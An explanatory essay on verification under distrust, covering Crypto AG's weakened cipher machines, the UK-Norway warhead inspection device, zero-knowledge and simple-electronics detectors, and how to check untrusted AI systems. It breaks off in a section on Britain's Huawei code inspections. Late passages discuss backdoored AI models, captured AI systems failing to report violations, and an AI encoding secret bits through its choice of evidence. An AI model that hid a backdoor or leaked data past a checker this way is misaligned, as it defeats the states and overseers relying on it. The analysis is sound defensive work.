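GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG, and that the company exported weak machines. But the service told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the firm. It preferred to collect the technical details it needed to break the machines too, and later obtained them with American consent. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any one time. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note on the subject. The defence minister first learned of it in August 2019.

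GPDel concluded that the cooperation had been legal but that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also found gaps in the records because the Swiss intelligence service had destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014. The evidence conflicts on whether Georg Stucky, a member of parliament on the company's board, knew who owned it. The CIA's history and other files record that managers told him in spring 1994. That May, a senior justice official pressed him to help identify the owners. Stucky told the committee in 2020 that he had not known he was working for a firm owned by American intelligence.

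The Crypto AG machines that the Swiss authorities used were secure. GPDel attributes this partly to the authorities' ability to examine the machines and influence their design, which was possible because the company developed and built them in Switzerland. Buying from a Swiss company did not guarantee security, since another Swiss firm sold insecure equipment to the federal government, including the intelligence services, and to two large companies. Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) notes that SRF identified the firm as Omnisec and one of the companies as the bank UBS.

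### Why neutrality is weak evidence

Customers had a sensible reason to prefer a Swiss supplier. Switzerland belonged to no military alliance and threatened nobody, so it seemed to have little motive to help one superpower read their messages. But customers could infer little about who owned a company from where it was based. Their trust in companies from neutral countries also made such a company a more valuable target for intelligence services.

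Suppose that a foreign intelligence service secretly controls 10 of the world's 100 suppliers. Such services prefer to capture companies that many governments trust, so 6 of the 10 are in neutral countries, compared with 27 of the 90 honest ones. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 10% chance of choosing a captured one. A buyer who insists on neutrality chooses among 33 companies, 6 of which are captured, so the risk rises to about 18%. The real proportions are unknown, and neutrality would lower the risk if captured suppliers were less likely than honest ones to be in neutral countries. A buyer cannot tell whether a neutral supplier is safer without knowing how intelligence services choose their targets.

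A supplier's good reputation is weak evidence of trustworthiness when customers can't see failures. They can tell when a lorry breaks down, but a customer whose messages are being read usually sees nothing wrong. Decades of satisfied customers therefore show only that Crypto AG's machines were reliable and easy to use. Algeria's reputation with Iran and the United States was better evidence, because both governments could see for themselves whether the hostages had left Iran.

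### What would have exposed the scheme earlier

Independent review would probably have had the best chance of detecting the fraud, if expert codebreakers had examined the complete design. The Swiss signals office had only one finished machine and a manual that did not match it. A customer with a contractual right to an explanation could have asked why they differed and refused to pay until the company answered. Even then, skill would have mattered as much as access. GPDel observes that the ability to check a cipher is inseparable from the ability to exploit its weaknesses, so a state able to detect the fraud might also be tempted to join it, as Switzerland did.

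Random sampling would have worked only if the customers had cooperated with one another. Inspectors at Votkinsk could have recognised a banned missile in an open canister, but a customer that opened ten of its own Crypto AG machines at random would have found ten identical weak machines. If all the customers, including the Swiss authorities, had drawn their machines at random from a common stock, the company could not have reserved the strong ones for buyers able to check them. It would have had to sell everyone strong machines or risk giving the Swiss a weak one. But governments rarely want to share their cipher designs, and many of Crypto AG's customers were rivals of one another.

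A customer that made its own machines would not have had to trust the supplier, though copying a bad design would still have left it exposed. GPDel similarly recommends that Switzerland use domestic suppliers that are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Two rivals that share a verifier cannot both do this, because a supplier from one country would be foreign to the other.

More background checks would probably not have helped. The police had legal powers and still could not identify the owners, and most of the staff were telling the truth when they said they knew nothing. Iran's interrogation of Bühler failed because he knew nothing either. Long trials in everyday use would not have exposed the problem, because the machines would have worked perfectly.

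Crypto AG's customers had no part in designing the products they bought. Two states commissioning a shared verifier could insist on designing it together, as Britain and Norway did with a device for inspecting warheads. Each would also expect the other to attempt a deception and would send its best people to look for one, a safeguard that no Crypto AG customer had. These protections would be weaker if one side had far better experts. A government without codebreakers could have attended every design meeting in Zug and still approved a weak cipher, and backdoors in AI models may be even harder to find.

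## The UK-Norway warhead inspection device

A state that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead can invite foreign inspectors to check, but it will show them only a sealed container and tell them that the warhead is inside. Opening the container, or studying the full readings of a radiation detector beside it, might reveal how the weapon works, but inspectors who do neither have only the host's word for what the container holds.

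Keeping warhead designs secret is a legal duty as well as a military habit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from helping any other state acquire nuclear weapons. Britain takes this to mean that an inspection must not reveal any design information to the inspector, according to *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British research that the Ministry of Defence requested.

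The review also describes an American trial from 1967, in which inspectors had to tell 40 real weapons from 32 fakes. With the least access, they were right less than half the time, although they would have scored 56% by calling every object real. With the most access, they were right about 80% of the time, but that much access conflicted with protecting classified information. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked together on a device that might ease this conflict.

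### How the information barrier works

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and releases only the result the parties have agreed to share. The UK-Norway device checks only whether a container holds weapons-grade plutonium. Plutonium comes as a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the element with different atomic masses. Weapons designers want a high proportion of plutonium-239 and little plutonium-240. The exact mixture in a warhead may be secret, so the device reveals only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

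Each isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. When a ray strikes the detector, a germanium crystal, it produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. An electronic unit sorts and counts the pulses. Its software calculates the ratio from the counts, compares it with the threshold, turns on a green or red light, and deletes the data.

Suppose the threshold is ten to one. Warheads with ratios of 12 to one and 16 to one both produce a green light, so the inspector cannot tell them apart. Plutonium from spent power-station fuel, at perhaps two or three to one, produces a red light. The threshold has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could repeat the test at 11, 12 and 13 to one would soon know the warhead's ratio almost exactly. In a joint paper for an NPT conference, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) similarly warned hosts that individually harmless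 answers may become sensitive when an inspector combines them.

### Authentication and certification

A coloured light is easy to fake, so the inspector needs authentication, meaning assurance that the device measures and reports accurately. The host needs certification, meaning assurance that the device leaks no secrets and is safe to use on the site. Either is fairly easy to provide without the other, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the United States. Providing both is difficult because each party wants to be the last to examine the device in private.

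A host left alone with the device overnight could replace a chip with one that turns on the green light whatever the detector picks up. If the inspector had it overnight, they could add a memory chip that keeps the readings after the software appears to have deleted them. Each private examination reassures the side that carries it out but worries the other, so more of them can't reassure both sides at once. Once the device has measured a warhead, the inspector can no longer take the whole device home to check it, because the host will fear that some secret data remain inside.

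The two sides want much the same design. MacArthur and colleagues list features that suit both, such as simple circuits, as few functions as possible, parts anyone can inspect, and no secret data left when the power is off. Neither side should be able to add a "black box", meaning any component the other does not fully understand, which would rule out a large AI model.

Software is hard to check even on a machine much simpler than an AI system. Inspectors can compare the program with an agreed copy, but this may miss tampering in external code the program calls or in the firmware, the software built into the hardware.

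### The initialisation problem

Even a device that works as intended may be measuring a decoy. Participants in a workshop that Britain and Norway held in December 2011 discussed how an inspector can know that a supposed warhead in a box "is really a warhead in a box", in the words of the UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop*. Specialists call this the initialisation problem.

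A device that checks attributes, such as the ratio of isotopes, cannot confirm that a container holds a warhead, because a host could put spare plutonium of the right grade in the container and keep the warhead. The alternative is to record the radiation pattern of one warhead as a template and compare later items with it. This would probably expose the spare plutonium, but only if the template came from a real warhead.

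An American government study of 1996–97, which Anderson and colleagues describe, suggested a way to make a template. The host would present several objects it declared to be the same type, and the inspector would choose a few. A computer would check whether their radiation patterns matched, without showing the data to either side, and store the average pattern under two locks. This would catch a host that mixed real warheads with decoys, but a host that presented only identical decoys would pass.

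According to the same study, identifying a genuine warhead might also require inspectors to follow it from a military base to the dismantling plant. A state has little reason to put decoys on the missiles it relies on, so a warhead that inspectors pick from a deployed missile is more likely to be real. But the state would have to let inspectors into some of its most sensitive military sites.

### The Trilateral Initiative

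The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had tried to build an information barrier a decade before Britain and Norway. Their Trilateral Initiative, which began in September 1996, aimed to put plutonium and uranium from surplus weapons under permanent international monitoring. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo for the verification research group VERTIC, the three parties chose not to tackle the initialisation problem. They considered confirming that each item came from a warhead but judged that this would put too many secrets at risk, so they agreed that the IAEA would accept material in secret shapes without establishing its origin.

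The barrier would check that plutonium was present, that it contained no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, and that its mass was above an agreed minimum. The device identified the isotopes from their gamma rays and worked out the mass by counting neutrons. The experts built and demonstrated a prototype.

The project ended in 2002 for political reasons. The Americans wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate an agreement. A separate American-Russian deal on plutonium in 2000 had drawn attention away from the project, and the new governments in both countries had other priorities.

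The working group concluded that there was no technical obstacle, but it had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA built the device, the two states might need 18 months to review it. The group preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would then take a sample to examine while the rest stayed under seal. The group also did not decide what would happen if a measurement gave a suspicious result.

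### Choosing units at random

Los Alamos researchers developed the idea of multiple copies further. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the host presents several supposedly identical units. The inspector randomly picks one to make the measurement and one or more to take home and dismantle. The units that leave the country have never been near a warhead, so they hold no secrets. The host does not know in advance how each unit will be used, so it cannot rig any of them without risking detection.

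Suppose the host supplies ten units and has rigged one. If the inspector picks five at random to dismantle, the rigged unit is among them half the time. If the host has rigged two, the inspector misses both only 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). The host also needs the inspector to pick a rigged unit from the remaining five to make the measurement.

| Rigged units out of ten | Chance that the inspector finds at least one | Chance that a rigged unit makes the measurement and none is found |
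|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Rigging more units therefore leaves the host worse off, though this depends on how many the inspector dismantles. If the inspector took only one unit home, a host that had rigged five would have a 28% chance of cheating successfully and a 50% chance of being caught.

These odds assume that inspectors always recognise a rigged unit when they take it apart. If they recognised it only 60% of the time, a single rigged unit would be found 30% of the time instead of 50%. Random selection also gives no protection against a design flaw that every unit shares, as with Crypto AG's machines. A backdoor in an AI model's weights would likewise be in every copy, so dismantling more machines would not make it easier to recognise.

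The chosen units must also stay unchanged until the measurement, which is hard to guarantee when one of them sits in the host's building. Testing that unit there is also awkward, because a realistic test needs kilograms of the host's plutonium. MacArthur and colleagues could not easily think of a way to put a sample in the device without the host knowing which sample it was, so a host that had rigged the device could make it work properly during the test.

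Their complete procedure therefore begins with joint design, so that both sides understand the device before anyone copies it. They assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed.

### What Britain and Norway built

Norwegian experts had reviewed Britain's earlier research and found that government scientists in nuclear-armed states dominated the discussion of information barriers. The reviewers wanted states without nuclear weapons involved early, because those states might not trust even a good device that they had no part in developing. The project that followed was the first of its kind between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. VERTIC took part as an independent observer.

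The two countries agreed on a design, and each built a prototype, Britain at its Atomic Weapons Establishment and Norway at two research institutes. They used commercial components and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, an inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the data. Both countries considered joint design essential because inspectors would see only a coloured light.

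In June 2009, the British and Norwegian teams tested the prototypes in Norway, in an exercise about two invented countries. The Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, Torland, and the British played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. Swapping roles helped protect real secrets and let each team see the other's difficulties. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. As the host's staff took the bomb apart over several days, the inspectors used the device four times, and it showed a green light each time.

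Between measurements, the inspectors relied on seals to show that nobody had opened a container or a door. They marked the seals with glitter set in adhesive, because the random pattern would be hard to copy. They then compared photographs of the pattern. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the hosts had too few staff, so some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

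Both teams still reported high confidence. The inspectors were satisfied that the objects declared as the bomb and its containers had gone through the dismantling process, but nothing they used could confirm that the object was the type of bomb the host had declared. The teams only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment, and, as Cliff and colleagues point out, the hosts did not try to cheat. The exercise mainly tested whether the procedures were workable and whether the two sides could cooperate, unlike the 1967 trial, which measured how often inspectors caught deception.

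In December 2010, Britain played the host at the Atomic Weapons Establishment and Norway sent the inspectors. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results, according to *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012). They could not find out how the containers were built, so they could not judge whether the host might fool the detector. They also had to use the host's seals, but choosing them at random partly made up for this. Much of the confidence in the 2009 results probably came from having a helpful host, though the comparison is rough because the site, roles and task had all changed.

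The partners built a second system in 2010 and then adapted the device to measure plutonium. In autumn 2012 they tested it on samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, then modified it to improve its accuracy. They tested the improved method on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in two languages to see which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a program called a compiler must translate it into the machine's instructions. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to those instructions, so there is less translation to check.

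By 2015, the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) described it as a "research tool" that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) lists only two attributes that the device verifies, the presence of plutonium-239 and the ratio of isotopes. The Trilateral design also checked the mass.

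### Trust, confidence and the choice of partners

The exercises left Britain and Norway unsure what inspectors meant when they reported high confidence. From 2013, they worked with King's College London on exercises for students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The King's researchers defined confidence as a judgement from evidence, and trust as a belief about another party's intentions. They controlled the technical information and human factors in each exercise, and studied their effect on the students' verdicts through questionnaires, interviews and observation. Six exercises had taken place by April 2015, but the researchers were still analysing the results.

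The two governments concluded from their exercises that inspectors grew more confident when they could follow an item without a break, when they understood how the site worked, and when the host tried to help. Vague or inconsistent information made them less confident. The governments also warned that inspectors who come to know their hosts may mistake trust in those people for confidence in the process. In 2009, the two teams became friendlier as the week went on. Rival states would need a process that gives them confidence even when they have very little trust in each other.

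The United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway in 2015 to form the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place in 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported. According to the Norwegian radiation authority, DSA, about 40 people from the four countries later took part in another exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where a little-used building stood in for a plant that makes and dismantles nuclear weapons.

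Britain and Norway were NATO allies throughout, and all four Quad countries now belong to the alliance. Both also had a diplomatic interest in success, since the research had become an important part of Britain's disarmament diplomacy, as FIIA's *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019) observes. No treaty has ever used the device, and its reported tests involved cobalt and plutonium samples, not warheads. It has not been tested against a host determined to cheat, and delegates at the 2011 workshop cautioned that real inspections might be more hostile than the British and Norwegian scenario. Other researchers have looked for still simpler equipment and for tests that never record the secret.

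## Simple trusted devices and capable AI

The UK-Norway device ran on a modern microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip. Proving that such a chip contains nothing extra is very hard, so some physicists have built detectors from electronics simple enough for both sides to understand completely. Others have designed tests that never record the secret. Both approaches make equipment easier to trust by limiting what it can do, but an AI verifier is attractive because it can do a great deal.

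### A detector built around a 1970s processor

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) observed that thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that a host would allow near a real warhead and an inspector would trust. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions.

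A chip this weak leaves little room for hidden functions. Its designers finished it in the 1970s, before anyone planned to use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip at high resolution, worked out its complete circuit, and built a working copy from individual transistors.

The detector compares an object with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as real. Each gamma ray that strikes the detector's crystal produces an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. The computer records 262,144 pulses, which should take two to three minutes at a distance of one metre, and sorts them into 12 broad energy bands. For each band, it subtracts the template's count from the new count, squares the difference, and divides by the template's count. If the template has 400 counts in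 a band, an object that produces 420 scores 1 (20²/400) for that band, and one that produces 480 scores 16. The object fails if its 12 scores add up to more than an agreed limit.

Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype with weak laboratory sources. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a little caesium and measured the two together another 150 times. The two sets of scores were clearly separate. The prototype's program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly two pages of typed text, so an expert could read every instruction.

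The argument from age has some gaps. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a host could hide a new chip with extra circuits inside an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for such changes with X-ray microscopy, or to confirm the age of the parts, but had not yet done either. The argument also doesn't apply to the two circuit boards they designed to connect the detector, though they published the designs. And the computer has to store the template, which is secret.

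Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) removed the computer altogether in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and single transistors, all large enough to X-ray or test one at a time. It counts neutrons that have passed through the object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy because faster neutrons arrive sooner. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the full signal from the detector.

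In a demonstration, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still replace a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, cables and power supply.

### A warhead test that never records the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed such proofs for mathematical statements. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed doing the same with physical objects. *Nature* published a later version in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

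Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with a game. Suppose Alice has two cups, each containing 30 marbles, and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He has evidence that the cups matched, but doesn't know they held 30. If the cups had held 30 and 25, Alice could have tried to cheat by preparing buckets of 70 and 75. But half the time Bob would have paired them the wrong way round and counted 105 and 95.

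In the warhead test, a reference warhead and the object under inspection take the place of the cups. A beam of neutrons passes through each one into a bank of detectors, which contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors have no electronics that anyone could tamper with. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes each detector to neutrons to preload it with as many bubbles as the warhead will prevent. If a detector would show 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way but only 300 behind the warhead, the host preloads it with 700. After a successful test, every detector shows about 1,000 bubbles, just as if there had been no warhead.

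Goldston points out in *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties* that the random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count of around 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. Because the host also uses neutrons to create the preload, the total varies by this amount whether the warhead let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles or 600.

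The inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors to put behind each object. If the test detects every mismatch, a host that has prepared one set to suit a fake therefore has a 50% chance of going undetected in each round and about a 3% chance over five rounds.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the odds that a host could cheat undetected with larger batches. If there are ten objects, including the reference warhead, the host's best plan is to present nine fakes, with nine sets of detectors to match them and one set to match the reference. The inspector's random choice puts that one set behind the reference a tenth of the time. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the host escapes detection 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). Repeating the test with newly prepared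 detectors would reduce this to under 4%.

The team also carried out the first experiment, using patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead. A matching pattern produced the expected flat result. Three of the four altered patterns were easy to detect. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that chance alone would produce about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small.

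A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, found several weaknesses in the proposal. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, explains that the test shows only that objects match, so they could all be empty containers. Inspectors still need some other reason to believe that the reference warhead is real, which is the initialisation problem that Britain and Norway faced. The reference warhead also has to be present at every inspection.

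A failed test can also leak secrets. If the neutron source did not switch on, for example, the detectors would show the whole preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. This makes it awkward to demonstrate the equipment, because inspectors will want to see it reject a fake. Marleau and colleagues suggested pooling the detectors after the measurement so nobody could tell where each had been. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) proposed photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host could then check the detectors in private for leaked secrets before releasing them, and the inspector could use the photographs to confirm that the host had not altered the detectors.

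*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a later design, in which the inspector makes the detectors and records how each one scatters laser light so that she can recognise them later. The host can X-ray them and destroy a random sample. This largely provides both authentication and certification, but only for a device that does one simple job.

### Why a large neural network is harder to trust

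An expert who spent one minute on each transistor in the 6502 processor would finish in less than two working weeks. At that rate, checking a model with 100 billion weights would take about 190,000 years of nonstop work. The expert would also learn little, because a single weight has no meaning on its own. The expert can compare the transistors with a circuit diagram that shows where each belongs, but no document specifies what the weights of a well-behaved model should be. Two states can confirm that they have identical copies of a model, but they cannot tell from this whether it is honest. They would have to rely mainly on testing it, and they can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs it might receive.

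Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers can identify patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes trace how these patterns contribute to an answer. This can reveal a problem, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts these methods with the physical measurements used in nuclear treaties, which trained experts can check against objective standards. It argues that interpretability cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. As of 2026, interpretability can therefore help investigate a model but cannot certify it to a rival government.

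Some researchers have nevertheless designed neural networks for inspecting warheads. These are far smaller than the models behind chatbots, and the researchers have tried to limit how much trust the networks require.

*Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check a warhead without storing its full gamma-ray spectrum. Each gamma ray slightly changes a set of running totals, and a neural network receives only the final totals. In simulations, the network recognised weapons-grade material with 86% accuracy, compared with 89% for a network that received the whole spectrum. Human analysts could not identify any of the spectra that the researchers tried to reconstruct from the totals, but the researchers had not yet proved that a better reconstruction method would also fail.

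Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, used a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting them. Their neural network compares an object with a reference warhead, and was right 93.8% of the time in simulations without encryption. The encrypted version had to be much smaller, examined only one point on the object, and was right 93.4% of the time. An independent authority would own the algorithm and limit access to it so that neither side could search it for weaknesses. Both states would then depend on that authority, as Crypto AG's customers depended on the company.

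*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, China Institute of Atomic Energy, 2025) describes a scheme meant to verify warheads without a reference warhead. The host would place a plastic wall with 400 holes between the warhead and the detectors, and would scramble the image by plugging 60% of the holes in a pattern the inspector does not know. A neural network trained on simulated measurements would then predict whether the object contained enough weapons-grade uranium for a chain reaction. The host and inspector would jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal it.

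In the simulations, the network also accepted loose pieces of uranium of the right quantity and grade. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that the network does not depend on secret details of a warhead's design. But it also means spare uranium could pass for a warhead, as spare plutonium could with the UK-Norway device. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the team still had to convince China's own military leaders that the system would not leak secrets, and then persuade other countries to accept it. Joint training would let both sides see what went into the network, though neither would get a readable account of what it had learned.

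### Judgements that simple devices cannot make

Inspections under the American-Soviet arms treaties relied mostly on simple measurements, as Baker notes. Negotiators had agreed that inspectors at Votkinsk would identify banned missiles largely by the length of their second stage. Compliance with an AI agreement would often be harder to reduce to a simple measurement. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes an agreement that would let each side use its computers for some purposes but not others. The same building, with the same chips and a similar electricity bill, could be used to train a medical model or one that attacks power grids. Verification is hardest in such cases, according to an article in War on the Rocks, because permitted and prohibited work share a site, and inspectors who get close enough to tell them apart may also discover vulnerabilities.

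To judge a computation's purpose, a verifier might have to read the code, training data and staff messages, and work out how they fit together. Judging intent is even harder. A program that searches for software flaws could help its owner repair or exploit them, and the only difference may be what the owner plans to do next.

Capability and inspectability conflict. Both sides can trust a simple device because they can work out in advance everything it might do. They can't do this for a system that judges the purpose of an activity, because its usefulness comes from responding sensibly to evidence that nobody anticipated. Better interpretability would ease the conflict. States can sometimes avoid it by choosing rules that a simple device can check, such as a cap on total computation, but a state could then do dangerous work that stays under the cap.

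### Small checkers for untrusted AI

A more promising approach is to have a capable but untrusted system produce evidence and a small trusted program check it. This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but once someone suggests 83 × 97, a pocket calculator can confirm it, whether the suggestion came from a friend or an enemy.

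Mathematicians already use AI in this way. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. In 2026, AI developers released several AI-generated proofs with Lean versions. A foreign government that distrusted a developer could write its own kernel and run it on its own computers. If that kernel was correct and accepted the proof, the proof would be valid even if the model had a backdoor.

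The same approach could settle some disputes about a cap on computation, such as whether a state has split one training run into two to stay under it. An AI system could search ten million log entries and report that the second run started from the weights the first run produced. A short program, which the accused state could read in full, could then confirm that the weights match, add up both runs' computation, and compare the total with the cap.

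This arrangement protects against false alarms much better than against misses. A captured AI system could fail to report the violation, leaving the checker with nothing to check. One remedy is for each state to supply its own AI system to search the records. Neither state would have to trust the other's system, because the checker would reject false accusations from either. But both systems would see secret records, so they would have to work in isolation and release only the checker's verdict. Releasing the evidence as well would be risky, because a system that could choose among 1,024 equally valid pieces of evidence could encode ten bits of secret information in its choice. The rules would therefore have to dictate which piece it used.

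To confirm that a state had complied, a checker would need evidence that covered every record in the log. An AI system could assign each hour of each chip's time to a declared run, and the checker could confirm that no hour was missing and no run exceeded the cap. But the checker would be checking only the log, so the two states would also need seals, inspections or trusted hardware to show that the log was genuine and complete. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) similarly presents its cryptographic system for declaring and tracking warheads as a complement to other verification methods.

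People also have to agree on the formal statement that the checker tests. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers. If the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. The kernel would confirm the proof, but someone has to read the statement to notice that it does not require the output to contain the original numbers.

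A state bound by a treaty may have a reason to exploit such gaps. If the checker counted two training runs as one only when their weights matched exactly, a state could change a few weights before restarting. Negotiators could allow for small changes, but would have to decide how small. Terms such as "military purpose" would be much harder to define formally. An AI system could at best point to relevant passages in the records and leave people from both states to judge them. Those people would see some of the secrets, and would not know what the system had left out.

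Research on very small nuclear tests shows that a verifier can accurately measure something other than what a treaty forbids. Nuclear-armed states mostly interpret the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as prohibiting any explosive test with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate that energy, using 66 million simulated measurements of test debris. They favoured a method based on decision trees, partly because it ranks the measurements by how much they affect the answer, which gives inspectors at least a partial explanation. The best model could tell whether a test was above or below the equivalent of one kilogram of TNT more than 95% of the time, even for tests within 100 grams of that threshold. But the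 gamma rays don't directly show whether the chain reaction sustained itself. The researchers suggest that their method could support a future treaty with an energy threshold, which states would first have to negotiate.

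## Britain's inspection of Huawei software

A checking program that two states can read in full protects them only if the machine runs that same program. British officials spent much of the 2010s trying to confirm that telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei ran the code they had inspected. Even with vetted experts, a secure building and Huawei's cooperation, they took eight years to confirm this for a handful of products.

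### A centre that Huawei paid for

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after it won work on BT's network upgrade in 2004. Under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, so that specialists could search its products for weaknesses. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, but they had to be British nationals with the clearance that intelligence officers need, and GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, sponsored their vetting, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Two GCHQ officials and one Huawei executive interviewed the candidates to succeed him.

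In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to reassure anyone, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* reported. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff or, failing that, stronger oversight and a government say in choosing them, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government chose stronger oversight because it thought a centre inside Huawei was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers.

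The Oversight Board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mostly from ministries and network operators. The board aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. Their first audit found that Huawei's British managers had been setting bonuses for the centre's staff and telling its managers only afterwards. The board considered this a low risk, and the centre's managers began reviewing the bonuses.

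The staff could read Huawei's source code and test its equipment in replicas of the operators' networks. They normally reported a flaw at the same time to Huawei, the affected operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ. If a flaw was nationally significant, they could delay giving Huawei the details while British operators protected themselves. This happened in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). An intelligence agency therefore knew about a serious flaw before Huawei, which sold equipment worldwide. A rival state in Huawei's position would have to assume that its inspector might exploit such a flaw elsewhere.

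### Matching the source code to the network

The staff in Banbury studied source code, but British networks ran binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Huawei compiled the binaries in China, and if it had used different source code, the staff would have missed the difference.

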